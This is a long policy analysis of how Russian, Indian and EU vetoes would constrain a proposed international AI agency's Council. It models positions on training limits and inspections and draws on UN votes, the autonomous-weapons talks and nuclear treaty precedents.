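Mandates can be rated by strength from 0, where the talks lapse, to 10, where states start negotiating a strict treaty at once. The positions given here are rough guesses. The adopted "elaborate" text is at 1.5, the 2 a.m. text at 4 and a mandate for a binding protocol at 8. Russia's ideal point is 1, the United States' is 3 and China's is 7. The status quo is 0 because the experts' old mandate was running out.

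The United States would accept anything up to 6, and China would accept anything on the scale. With only those two vetoes, the binding protocol fails because the United States rejects it, so Russia's veto is redundant for that text. The 2 a.m. text passes with two vetoes, but Russia accepts nothing above 2, so adding its veto leaves only the "elaborate" text. The unanimity core runs from 3 to 7, and Russia's ideal point is outside it, on the same side as the status quo.

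The result depends heavily on the United States' ideal point. If it were below 2, the United States would have rejected the 2 a.m. text too, and Russia's veto would have been redundant throughout. Some evidence suggests that it was below 2. The American working paper denied any need for new prohibitions, and the 2 a.m. text explicitly mentioned them. The United States may also have kept quiet because Russia was already objecting, just as China could abstain in the Security Council knowing that Russia would veto.

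On the other hand, the 2 a.m. text did not commit the United States to a treaty, and the instrument it described could still have been non-binding, as the Americans preferred. With Russia absent, the Americans would have had to block the text themselves, in front of a large majority, to avoid a word that committed them to little. A conference with two vetoes would most likely have produced a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument, perhaps without the reference to prohibitions. Russia's veto therefore probably narrowed the outcome, but not by much, because the United States could still have blocked a binding protocol later.

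At the real conference, removing Russia's veto would still have left 125 members with vetoes besides the United States and China. The Guardian reported that Japan, Turkey, the United Kingdom and others also resisted a binding law. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026) lists France and Germany among 50 states calling for a strict negotiating mandate in October, but later coverage describes them as supporters of a non-binding agreement. Efforts had also failed before the 2026 conference. According to Events in Focus (2026), a small group of military powers that included Russia, the United States and India had consistently blocked negotiations.

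Russia's veto mattered more clearly on procedure. The reports record no opposition to the agenda from the United States or China, so if only those two had held vetoes, the conference would probably have adopted an agenda on the first morning. The UN Security Council avoids this problem because its members cannot veto procedural decisions. The founders of an AI agency could avoid it too by writing its Council's procedures into the treaty or by letting a majority settle them.

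### How an American change of position alters Russia's veto

In 2024 the General Assembly voted on a general resolution about AI in the military domain and its effects on international security. The United States supported it, and only Russia and North Korea voted against. If the resolution had needed the consent of the United States, China and Russia, Russia alone would have blocked it. When the resolution came up again in the Assembly's disarmament committee in November 2025, the United States joined Russia in opposing it. Russia's veto would then have been redundant, because a US veto would have blocked the resolution anyway.

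The effect is easier to see on the scale used for the Geneva talks. China stays at 7, Russia at 1, and the status quo at 0, and only the United States' position changes.

| American ideal point | Mandates that pass with American and Chinese vetoes | Mandates that pass with a Russian veto as well |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 2 |
| 3 | 0 to 6 | 0 to 2 |
| 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

When the United States is close to China, Russia's veto removes four-fifths of the possible mandates. When the United States moves to 0.5, Russia is inside the core and its veto is absorbed. So Russia's veto would do the most damage when the United States and China are closest, which is also when they are most likely to found an AI agency.

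Two other votes date from the period when Washington and Moscow were both opposed. In late 2025 they voted against a resolution on the risks of putting AI into the systems that command and control nuclear weapons. On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge CCW members to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons. According to 日本時事新聞, the opponents were the United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus.

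In October both governments voted against a call for negotiations, but three weeks later, of the two, apparently only Russia still refused to accept the word "negotiations". The American position may not have changed. General Assembly resolutions are recommendations that no state can veto, so a vote against one has little consequence. A government may oppose a text in New York that it would not be willing to block alone in Geneva. These votes are fairly good evidence of which side a government is on, but poor evidence of what it would veto.

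They also cover different subjects, since the general resolution was not about autonomous weapons. Its wording could also change from year to year. But the American reversal between 2024 and 2025 coincided with a change of president, which suggests that the American position changed more than the wording did. An AI treaty would have to last through many American elections. If its founders admitted Russia while the United States shared Russia's dislike of binding rules, Russia's veto would look harmless, but Russia could use it to block stricter rules that a later president wanted.

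### From weapons to training limits

Russia's resistance in Geneva is weak evidence about how it would vote on a limit for AI training. Drones are central to its war in Ukraine, and binding rules could restrict weapons it wants to use there. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues starts to require approval when training takes 10^22 FLOP, and image-recognition software small enough to run on a drone usually takes far less. Russia could therefore sign the treaty and continue developing most of its autonomous weapons.

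Russia also has much less AI computing capacity than the United States or China, so a ban on the largest training runs would stop fewer of its projects. The ban could still affect Russia, which could plausibly assemble the equivalent of a thousand Nvidia H100 chips. Running at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, a thousand H100s would reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about a month. But the founders already run far larger systems and would have to give up far more.

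A country in that position might want a very low limit to hold back stronger rivals. Its veto would then matter only when the founders wanted to raise the limit, as with the veto holder at 21 in the earlier example. Or it might want a higher limit that left it room to catch up. Neither Russia's votes on weapons nor its membership in China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization shows which limit it would prefer, though its membership does show that it does not reject AI institutions as such.

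Inspections are a more likely source of conflict than the training limit. The draft's limit of 16 H100s for unmonitored clusters is low enough to affect computers that a government might use for intelligence or weapons research. Russia has good reason to fear foreign inspectors at such sites while it is at war with Ukraine, which the West has armed.

Suppose Russia is at (0, −1) on the earlier two-issue map, wanting weaker inspections than either founder, at (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Its veto removes nothing from the winset if the status quo is (0, 2), where inspections are too intrusive for all three, but removes 61 per cent if it is (0, −2), where they are too weak even for Russia. Russia's veto would therefore rule out the largest share of possible changes when the agency was trying to strengthen its inspections.

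### What Russia might hold out for

Russia might also use a Council veto to demand concessions on other matters. It could seek relief from American export controls, which keep advanced AI chips from Russia, and from Western sanctions, which restrict much of its trade.

The Geneva talks are not a clear example of this. The reports mention no Russian demand about sanctions, and Russia had reason to dislike the wording itself. But Løvold does describe a tactic that would suit a hold-out. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly insisted that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Other delegates suspected a *two-level game*, in which a negotiator uses constraints at home, real or invented, to win concessions abroad. The majority kept offering concessions through the night while Russia waited.

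The draft treaty's thirty-day rule for emergency changes would create similar deadlines. If the Director-General lowered the training limit after an alarming discovery, Russia might agree with the change and still withhold its vote until the last day. Its threat to let the old limit return would be credible if it was less worried about the discovery than the founders were, because it would then have less to lose.

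China could not give Russia most of what it wanted, since the sanctions and chip controls are mainly American and European. Washington would therefore have to make concessions for a rule that benefited both founders, and it might suspect that Beijing was content to let it do so. The United States and China could promise each other, without Russia, to keep to the lower limit. This would reduce the concessions Moscow could demand, but it would be least useful if the discovery let countries with few chips train dangerous systems.

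Status could also motivate Russia. It ranked equally with the United States in Cold War arms control, and a seat beside the two leading AI powers would restore some of that standing. This might make Russia easier to work with, but it might equally encourage Moscow to cast an occasional veto to show that the others could not ignore it.

CCW members can bypass a state that holds out, but a Council of this kind could not. Under Article 8 of the convention, a majority of the members (at least 65) can agree to call a negotiating conference open to all states (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). The founders of an AI agency are unlikely to copy that rule, because a majority that could bypass Russia's veto could also bypass theirs.

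## India: a veto holder between the two powers or apart from them

A third veto is absorbed, and therefore harmless, only if its holder's preferred policy lies on the line between the founders' ideal points. India is allied with neither the United States nor China. It buys weapons from Russia, works with the United States on defence and has an unsettled border with China. Its non-alignment makes it look like a natural choice for a third veto, but doesn't show that it meets this condition, because a government can stay out of both camps while wanting something that neither founder wants.

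On 2 November 2026, India voted against a United Nations resolution that neither the United States nor China opposed. The resolution, from Pakistan and Belarus, was about controlling conventional arms region by region. The General Assembly's disarmament committee approved it by 180 votes to 2, with no abstentions, and Israel cast the other vote against it, according to The New Indian Express' *India, Israel vote against UN draft on regional arms control* (2026). Mishra's *India, Israel vote against Pak-backed UN resolution* (2026) reports that India regards arms control as a global issue and denied coordinating with Israel. A limit covering only South Asia would apply to Pakistan's forces but not to China's, which India faces on its northern border. If the resolution had needed the consent of the United States, China and India, India alone would have blocked it.

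Non-aligned countries also disagree with each other. Sri Lanka and India both belong to the Non-Aligned Movement. In September 2026, Sri Lanka called for a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2026). India had argued two years earlier that such negotiations would be premature.

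### What India wants from AI

India hosted the fourth global AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) presents the meeting as India's bid to become a counterweight to the United States and China, and as a shift in focus from theoretical hazards to spreading AI's benefits. A government seeking to be a counterweight has some reason to differ from both powers.

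The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) starts from the principle that AI fulfils its promise only when everyone shares the benefits. It also stresses respect for national sovereignty, according to Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*. The signatories listed by ThePrint (2026) include the United States, China, Russia and the European Union. The declaration had 88 signatories at first (86 countries and two international organisations), and Vikaspedia gives a later total of 91.

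The New Delhi declaration contained no concrete commitments, only voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capabilities, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). The United States had refused to sign the declaration of the previous summit, in Paris in 2025, so its signature in New Delhi suggests that the new text required little of it. India's success as a host is therefore weak evidence that it could find a position between the two powers on a binding rule.

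India's domestic policy gives a better idea of what it would want from an AI agency. Its November 2025 governance guidelines rely on existing laws and voluntary measures instead of a new AI law. The government also subsidises computing power for companies and researchers who could not otherwise afford it. The cabinet approved this programme in 2024, and it began with a target of at least 10,000 AI chips. At the speed assumed earlier for Russia's chips, 10,000 Nvidia H100s would reach the draft treaty's training limit in about three days. The treaty would therefore restrict this existing programme, and most of the chips would have to move into monitored facilities.

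India might accept those restrictions in return for access to computing power or models. In an invented example, the agency decides how far to tighten the training limit and how much access to share with other countries, and each government weights the two issues equally. With positions written as (tightening, sharing), the status quo is (0, 0), Power A wants (1, 0) and Power B wants (2, 0). India wants (0, 2), which means no tightening and a lot of sharing.

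If the founders propose one step of tightening and no sharing, India refuses, because its squared distance from the policy would rise from 4 to 5. If they add half a step of sharing, India accepts, because its squared distance would fall from 4 to 3.25. A and B still gain from this package, since A's squared distance falls from 1 to 0.25 and B's from 4 to 1.25.

India's veto reduces the area of the winset from 3.14 to 0.96, a loss of 69 per cent. If the founders accept about 0.8 steps of sharing, they can still tighten the training limit by almost 1.6 steps, compared with almost 2 without India. They mostly lose the chance to tighten the limit without giving anything in return. This trade is possible only if the council votes on both issues together, because India would block any tightening in a separate vote on the training limit.

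Sharing might also be harder to agree on than the example assumes. The founders would be adopting the treaty because they considered advanced AI dangerous, so they might refuse to share the most capable models. Access to older models, or to computing power inside monitored facilities, would be easier to offer, but India may not consider that enough.

### From opposition to support on autonomous weapons

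India's record on autonomous weapons is the best evidence of how it votes on AI rules, although the draft treaty's agency would not regulate them. In November 2023 the United Nations' disarmament committee approved its first resolution on these weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. India voted against it with Russia, Belarus, Mali and Niger, according to the UN's *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023). China abstained, and the United States voted in favour.

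The resolution only expressed concern, asked for governments' views and requested a report. If it had needed the consent of the United States, China and India, with abstentions not counted as vetoes, India alone would have blocked it. India was also the only state to vote against two of its paragraphs. One affirmed that international law, including human rights law, applies to autonomous weapons. The other warned that the weapons might start an arms race or lower the threshold for conflict.

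India then moved towards the majority, abstaining in 2024 and voting in favour in 2025. In October 2026 it was not among the five states that opposed the call for negotiations.

Part of this movement came from the sponsors. India (2024) objected that human rights law and international criminal law were outside the committee's remit, and that separate talks would duplicate the Geneva expert group's work. A year later, India (2025) thanked the sponsors for trying to meet its concerns. It still abstained on a paragraph about human rights law, but its explanation no longer mentioned criminal law. India's ideal point may therefore have moved less than its votes did.

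India has consistently preferred to negotiate in Geneva, where the consensus rule of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) gives it a veto that it lacks in the General Assembly. The United States also opposed separate talks in 2023, and China has praised the convention, so an Indian veto over where to negotiate would probably have been redundant.

India has been less definite about what the negotiations should produce. In *Statement by Ambassador Anupam Ray at the Group of Governmental Experts*, Ray (2024) said India favours binding arms control treaties in principle, but he wanted much more work done before negotiations on one for autonomous weapons. He offered support for a political agreement in the meantime. He also linked any restrictions to "military reality", meaning that armed forces were already using such weapons on an unprecedented scale. *India and the Global LAWS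 Debates*, from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, describes a similar effort to balance the laws of war against technological independence and defence readiness.

India's position had changed little by June 2026. That month, NDTV reported, an Indian representative told a UN meeting that discussion of autonomous weapons must stay grounded in "operational realities" and respect national jurisdictions. He also raised unequal access to the talks on governing AI, a concern about participation that India also raises over civilian AI.

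India's actions at the Geneva conference in November are less clear. Before it began, the head of the campaign Stop Killer Robots told Edwards that only about a dozen states opposed a binding instrument, naming the United States, Israel and Russia. India may have been another, since it had helped block earlier efforts. But Løvold reports no Indian objection to the 2 a.m. text. That text left open whether the result would be legally binding, which fits the position Ray had described.

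On the earlier scale of mandates, India's support for a political agreement would put it perhaps between 2.5 and 4, near the United States at 3. At either end of that range, India would accept the 2 a.m. text, which was at 4. At 2.5 it would reject a binding protocol at 8, but so would the United States. An Indian veto would have made no difference to either text unless India was privately much closer to Russia, and India had little reason to reveal such a position while Russia was already refusing.

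### The nuclear precedent

India has a long record of opposing arms control rules that preserve other countries' advantages. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970, recognises only five nuclear powers, the states that had tested a weapon before 1967. China qualified with a test in 1964, while India first tested in 1974 and has never joined. Indian governments call the treaty discriminatory because it bars all other members from acquiring nuclear weapons but sets no deadline for the five to give theirs up. Its members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

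India still contests texts that build on the NPT. In 2025 it was one of five states that requested votes on a resolution about disarmament promises made at NPT conferences, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). The United States, Britain and France were among the others, so India's request alone does not show what it objected to.

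The nuclear test ban treaty is a closer parallel to a Council veto. By August 1996 the United States and China were both ready to accept the text, but the conference negotiating it in Geneva worked by consensus, and India refused, partly because the treaty set no timetable for nuclear disarmament. Supporters then took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it by a majority vote. The treaty still cannot take effect until India and a list of other states ratify it. India has not signed, but the treaty would be blocked for now anyway because the United States and China have not ratified it either.

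India has accepted strict rules when they apply to everyone. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons for all members and allows international inspections, and had destroyed its declared stockpile by 2009. It also lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect the civilian nuclear reactors it has listed, but not its military nuclear sites. India would therefore probably not object to inspection itself, but it would want to keep inspectors away from military computers.

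Like the chemical weapons ban, the training limit drafted by Scher and colleagues is the same for the United States, China and everyone else. A limit could even help India. Without one, the leading countries might pull much further ahead, and a superintelligence built in California or Beijing would endanger Indians too.

But the draft treats countries unequally in other ways. An Indian laboratory would need American and Chinese inspectors to approve its larger runs, while an American one would not need India's approval, even if India sat on the Council. The founders would also keep the expertise gained from larger runs before the treaty. If they could also keep using the models from those runs, the limit would look to India much like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which counts only countries that tested a bomb before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states.

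India is therefore likely to raise the same objection, though perhaps in a form that the founders could meet. In 2008, at Washington's urging, the countries that control nuclear exports exempted India from their usual ban on nuclear trade with states outside the NPT, and India agreed to more inspections of its civilian reactors. India accepted this arrangement because it improved its own position, even though the wider hierarchy remained. It might accept the agency on similar terms if it had a Council seat and an Indian inspector took part in approval decisions.

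The founders could also give the training limit an expiry date, so that India would not have to accept the present order indefinitely. But the Council would then have to agree to each renewal, and India could let the limit lapse by withholding its vote. A limit that continued until the Council changed it would prevent this, though India would be less willing to sign.

### Where an Indian veto would matter

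An Indian veto would probably restrict some of the agency's decisions and have no effect on others.

| Decision | Probable effect of India's veto | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the training limit for everyone | Redundant | Moderate |
| Lowering the training limit | Blocks some cuts, unless India gets something in return | Moderate |
| Exempting a joint project of the founders | Blocks it, unless India can take part | Fairly high |
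| Inspecting commercial data centres | Mostly redundant | Low |
| Searching a suspect site in India | Blocks it if India objects | High |
| Giving Pakistan a Council seat | Blocks it | High |

A higher limit would leave more room for India's own programme, so India would have little reason to oppose an increase that both founders wanted. But it would object to an exception for the founders alone. If they wanted to study dangerous models together in one secure laboratory, with a higher limit than anyone else, they might see this as a safety measure, but India could see it as a new version of the nuclear hierarchy.

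The most certain effect of giving India a full veto is that it could stop a challenge inspection of a suspicious facility on its own territory, whatever its views on the training limit or on AI in general. The founders could prevent this by barring members from voting on inspections of their own territory, but they would then have to decide whether to accept the same rule themselves.

India's probable response to a lower limit is harder to judge. Its support for access and its dislike of unequal treaties both suggest that it would ask for something in return, but it is unclear what. Nobody has offered India such a treaty, so it has not had to say which limit it would accept. A serious accident could also change its position quickly. Even without one, its votes on autonomous weapons went from opposition to support in two years.

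China might prevent India from getting a veto. Since 2016 it has opposed India's admission to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which granted India the 2008 exemption. China's stated reason is that India has not signed the NPT. The group admits members by consensus, as the AI agency's Council would.

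## The European Union: a veto that 27 governments must agree to use

In February 2026 America's European allies voted with China and Russia, and against the United States, to set up a scientific panel on AI. The UN General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Only Paraguay voted with the United States. AP reported that an American diplomat called the panel an overreach and said her government would not hand authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence.

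This vote is weak evidence that the European Union (EU) would take positions close to China's in an AI agency, because the panel only writes an annual report on AI's opportunities and risks. It cannot inspect a data centre or limit a training run. The EU and China both supported the panel but wanted different things from it. After the vote, the EU stressed the panel's scientific independence, while China asked it to concentrate on helping countries build their own AI capacity.

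The EU also differs from Russia and India in that 27 governments would share its seat. Whether its veto limited the changes the agency could make would depend on both how those governments decide and what they want.

### With China on one issue, with the United States on another

The EU and China also both signed a declaration calling for open, inclusive and ethical AI at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, while the United States and Britain did not, according to The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025). The declaration covers only civil uses of AI, according to a note at the top of the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), so it does not show how the EU would vote on inspecting military computers. EU members have not even agreed whether rules on autonomous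 weapons should be binding.

The EU is further from China on civil rights than the United States is. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI, including social scoring, and restricts police use of live facial recognition. Bayer (2025), in *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, places countries on two scales, one from liberal to illiberal government and the other from corporate to social interests. In her view, Western Europe is close to the United States on the first scale and further from it on the second. She recommends keeping human rights out of a global AI treaty so that governments with different values can sign it. If the agency only limited training and tracked chips, the disagreement with China over civil rights might rarely come up.

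The AI Act gives some indication of what the EU might want from a training limit. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the developer must then assess and reduce the risks. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would set its ban on training at a tenth of that level. The EU already regulates AI by the computation used in training, but it supervises the largest models instead of banning them. Its governments have not had to say what they would do if the United States and China both wanted a ban.

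They have since relaxed other parts of the law. On 29 June 2026 they approved amendments that postpone the rules for high-risk uses to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The website Your AI Reference reports that the amendments leave the main duties of general-purpose model developers unchanged. Those duties are the part of the law closest to the agency's work, so the delays do not show that the EU would want a looser training limit.

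The EU's plans for its own computing capacity are a stronger reason to expect that. When EU leaders met in Dublin on 13 November 2026, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said Europe was planning seven AI "gigafactories" for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). The Commission has described a gigafactory as a centre with about 100,000 advanced chips. If these were Nvidia H100s running at the speed assumed for India's chips, one centre would reach the draft treaty's training limit in about seven hours. But the plan has stalled because governments disagree about the EU budget for 2028 to 2034, according to Stanciuc's *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* (2026). Without gigafactories, the EU might, like Russia, want either a stricter limit or a looser one.

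Inspections of civilian sites would be less new to Europe. Euratom inspectors have checked civilian nuclear material in member states for decades, though not material for military use. The AI Act also lets the Commission demand documents from model developers and test their models.

| Issue | The EU's probable position | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A role for the UN | Close to China | Moderate |
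| Civil rights | Beyond the United States, away from China | Fairly high |
| Training limit | Unclear, perhaps looser than the founders want | Low |
| Inspecting civilian data centres | Perhaps stricter than either founder | Low |

Suppose the agency decides how much authority to give to international bodies and how intrusive its inspections should be. The United States is at (−1, 0) and China at (1, 0), so they differ only about authority. If the EU were also at (1, 0), its veto would add nothing to China's. But suppose the EU is at (1, 1), sharing China's view of international authority but wanting more intrusive inspections. If the status quo is (0, 2), with inspections too intrusive for all three, the EU's veto shrinks the winset by 62 per cent, from 7.07 to 2.72. If the status quo is (0, −2), with inspections too weak for all three, its veto removes nothing. The EU would therefore obstruct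 the founders when they wanted to relax inspections, whereas Russia would probably obstruct them when they wanted to strengthen inspections.

### One seat and 27 positions

Representing the EU as a single point on a map is a simplification. Tsebelis calls a body that must first vote internally a *collective veto player*, and how much such a body restricts change depends on its internal voting rule.

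If a simple majority is enough, he replaces the body with one imaginary member near the middle. The body can accept slightly more changes than that member would, because different majorities can form behind different proposals. A *qualified majority*, which requires a larger share of the votes than a simple majority, makes change harder, and the body may be unable to accept any change. If the members must be unanimous, each of them is a veto player.

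The training limit illustrates the difference. As before, the present limit is 24 (10^24 FLOP), Power A wants 23 and Power B wants 22, so the two could agree on any limit between 22 and 24 by themselves. Suppose the limits preferred by the EU's 27 governments are spaced 0.1 apart from 21.9 to 24.5, and a qualified majority requires 18 governments. The founders propose 22. Eleven governments prefer 22 to the present limit, 15 prefer the present limit, and one is indifferent. Neither side has 18 votes, so the EU has no position.

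The outcome depends on how the agency treats a member without a position. If every member has to vote yes, the proposal fails. If a proposal passes unless a member objects, this one passes, because the EU could not agree to object either.

| EU governments needed for a decision | New limits that can pass if the EU must vote yes | New limits that can pass unless the EU objects |
|---|---|---|
| 14 (simple majority) | Between 22.4 and 24 | Between 22.4 and 24 |
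| 18 (qualified majority) | Between 23.2 and 24 | Between 22 and 24 |
| All 27 | None | Between 22 and 24 |

Requiring unanimity inside the EU can therefore make its veto very restrictive or almost meaningless. If the EU must vote yes, the government at 24.5 can block every cut alone. If the EU must object, all 27 governments have to agree to use the veto, and the government at 21.9 would never agree to block a cut to 22. The draft by Scher and colleagues uses both rules, since an objection stops an ordinary proposal and an emergency change lapses without approval. The founders would need to say whether silence counts as approval.

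This also changes when the EU's veto is absorbed. With a simple majority, only the median government has to be between the founders. If the EU needs a qualified majority to vote yes, two governments must be in that range. In the example, these are the government at 23.6, which decides how far the EU will lower a limit, and the one at 22.8, which decides how far it will raise one. Both would have to be between 22 and 23. Under unanimity, all 27 governments would have to be in that range.

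### Which rules would decide the EU's vote

Article 218 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020) governs how the EU joins international agreements and how it votes in the bodies they create. Ministers from the 27 governments make these decisions in the Council, normally by qualified majority. They must be unanimous if an agreement covers a field in which the EU's own decisions require unanimity. The Institute for Government's *UK–EU future relationship* lists foreign and security policy as one such field.

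A qualified majority generally needs 55 per cent of the governments, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population, and blocking one takes at least four governments. EU leaders agreed on these thresholds in 2004, after Poland and Spain had vetoed an easier rule the year before. Tsebelis calculated that under these thresholds about 10 per cent of all possible combinations of the then 25 members could pass a decision, compared with 3.6 per cent under the existing rule and 22.5 per cent under the rule that Poland and Spain vetoed. As he acknowledges, the calculation does not account for what governments want, and so for which coalitions are likely to form.

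A single member government could probably stop the EU from joining the agency. The agency would exist for security reasons, and its rules would cover military computers. EU members remain responsible for their own national security, so they would probably have to join separately alongside the EU, as they did in its partnership agreement with Kazakhstan. Each member would then ratify the treaty under its own constitution, which can add more vetoes. In October 2016, the parliament of Wallonia, a region of Belgium, held up the EU's trade agreement with Canada for about two weeks.

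The European Parliament would also hold a veto at this stage, because its consent is necessary for agreements that set up institutions or have important budgetary effects, unless they deal only with foreign and security policy. Any member state could also ask the EU's Court of Justice whether the treaty was lawful. If the Court found it unlawful, the treaty could not take effect for the EU unless it or the EU's own treaties were amended.

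Ratification, the last stage, can undo an agreement among governments. *Reforming the equilibrium?* (König and Finke, 2007) describes how 25 governments, each with a veto, adopted a modest reform of the EU's treaties that kept as many provisions as it changed. French and Dutch voters then rejected it.

Once the EU had joined, a single government would have less power over ordinary votes. *European Commission v Council of the European Union* (2018) was about the position the EU should take in a council set up with Kazakhstan. EU ministers had adopted the position unanimously because parts of the partnership concerned foreign policy. The Commission argued that a qualified majority was enough, and the EU's Court of Justice annulled the decision. The Court held that the decision's main subject determined the voting rule, and that its links to foreign policy were too weak to require unanimity.

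The ministers tried another approach with Armenia, splitting the EU's position into two decisions. They adopted one by qualified majority and the other, based on foreign policy, by unanimity. The Court of Justice of the EU (2021) annulled both and repeated that a qualified majority is the normal rule.

Applied to the AI agency, these judgments suggest that the EU's internal rule would vary from one decision to the next.

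| Decision | Probable rule inside the EU | Could one EU government prevent a yes vote? |
|---|---|---|
| Joining the agency | Unanimity and national ratification | Yes |
| Changing the training limit for companies | Qualified majority | No |
| Changing the limit on unmonitored chip clusters | Qualified majority, unless security is the main purpose | Uncertain |
| Searching a suspected military site | Unanimity | Yes |
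| Admitting another veto holder | The procedure for amending the treaty | Probably |

The middle rows would cause the most argument. The founders would see a lower training limit as a security matter. An EU government that disliked the limit would have good reason to agree, because classifying it as security would give that government a veto. The Commission would probably describe the same limit as product regulation, as it does with the AI Act. A dispute over the voting rule could last longer than the emergency that led to the proposal. The judgment on Kazakhstan, for example, came eighteen months after the decision it annulled.

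### Holding out for something else

So far this report has assumed that every government votes for whichever policy is closer to what it wants, and the absorption rule depends on that assumption. A government that *holds out* violates it. To win a concession on something else, the government blocks a change it could accept.

After the disputed presidential election in Belarus in August 2020, EU foreign ministers agreed in principle to impose sanctions on the officials responsible for fraud and violence. Cyprus said it supported the sanctions, but in September it refused to approve them because it wanted the EU to impose sanctions on Turkey as well, for drilling for gas in waters that Cyprus claims. EU sanctions require unanimity, so one of the smallest members could stop the other 26. Cyprus dropped its veto on 2 October, after EU leaders had warned Turkey that it might face sanctions if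 the drilling continued, and the EU imposed sanctions on 40 Belarusians.

If Belarus had been the only issue, Cyprus's veto would have been absorbed, because Cyprus wanted much the same as the other governments. Even with Turkey as a second issue, Cyprus would have accepted sanctions on Belarus alone if it had voted by distance, because they would have moved policy closer to what it wanted and left policy on Turkey unchanged. Cyprus refused them because it expected a better offer. After a delay of about seven weeks, it got a warning to Turkey instead of the sanctions on Turkey it had asked for. In the AI agency, a delay that long would outlast an emergency limit, which lapses after thirty days.

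Poland and Spain's veto in 2003 was different because they objected to the proposal itself. Under the existing rules, each had 27 votes in the Council of Ministers and Germany had 29, although Germany had about twice their population. The proposed rule would have removed that advantage. According to press reports that Tsebelis quotes, mediators considered delaying the reform or raising its population threshold, both of which concerned the voting rule. Unlike the Cypriot veto, which could not have been predicted from governments' views on Belarus, this one could have been predicted from what governments wanted from the reform.

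Small states can hold out in the EU partly because the others cannot expel them. The political scientist Jonathan Slapin argues that a veto gives real power only when leaving an organisation is very unlikely, according to Flexpub's description of his book. If the United States or China could credibly threaten to replace the agency with a bilateral agreement, an EU government would have less to gain from delay. But that threat would apply to all 27 EU governments, including any that sided with the founders.

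### Why governments so often leave their vetoes unused

Hold-outs like this one attract attention because they are unusual. In *Why Don't Veto Players Use Their Power?*, König and Junge (2009) examined 48 proposed EU laws, most of them introduced between 1999 and 2001, when the EU had 15 members. Experts had estimated each government's position on every disputed issue, usually on a scale from 0 to 100, and how much it cared about the issue. König and Junge used these estimates to predict whether each government would prefer the proposal to the status quo, then compared their predictions with the minutes of the ministers' final meetings.

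Where the law required unanimity, the model predicted 47 refusals, but no government voted against anything. Under qualified majority voting, governments cast only 14 votes against, and all 48 proposals passed. Overall, the model was wrong about nearly a quarter of the votes, mostly because governments supported proposals that it predicted they would reject.

Part of the explanation is that the Commission chooses what to propose. In the wider set of proposals from which the 48 came, about 46 per cent of the governments' positions favoured more European integration than the status quo, only about 5 per cent favoured less, and 20 per cent favoured the status quo. The rest were unknown. Governments that agree on the direction of a change can then negotiate over its size.

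König and Junge attribute much of the remaining consensus to *logrolling*, in which a government supports a proposal it dislikes in return for support on one it cares about. To test whether such deals were possible, they combined each proposal with up to nine others from the same policy area or the same period. They tried 1,000 random combinations of each size and calculated how many governments would gain from each package as a whole. Expected support rose quickly when they linked a few proposals. When they replaced the real positions with random ones, linking proposals hardly changed expected support, so package size alone did not explain the rise.

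This shows that governments could have made beneficial trades, but not that they did. Records of final votes also omit veto threats, as they do at the Security Council. For example, a record of the unanimous vote on the Belarus sanctions would not show Cyprus's earlier refusal.

A hold-out and a logroll both link one decision to another, and the EU offers many opportunities for both. Its governments deal with farming, fisheries, budgets and much else at the same time, so the other 26 could often compensate a reluctant member without asking Washington or Beijing for anything, whereas the founders would have to make any concession to Russia themselves. But an EU government that wanted something only a founder could give, such as lower American tariffs, would still have a reason to hold out. And if the EU's support for a training limit depended on a bargain over farm subsidies, the founders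 might find it hard to reopen the limit a year later.

The main difficulty would be time. The EU can decide quickly on a statement without legal force. On 5 February 2025, its governments received a request to let the Commission endorse the Paris declaration, according to the Council of the EU's *Written procedure to approve the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025). All had agreed by the following evening, after two extensions of the deadline, according to the Council's *End of written procedure* (2025). A binding cut in the training limit, which could stop work at a European company, would need more negotiation.

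Article 218 lets the EU do most of that negotiating in advance. The ministers can authorise the EU's representative to approve changes to the treaty on their behalf if the treaty allows a simplified procedure or lets its own council make them. The ministers could do this when the EU joined, for example by letting the Commission approve any emergency cut of up to a factor of ten. A government that wanted to hold out would then have to do so before the emergency, while the ministers were still discussing the terms of the authorisation.
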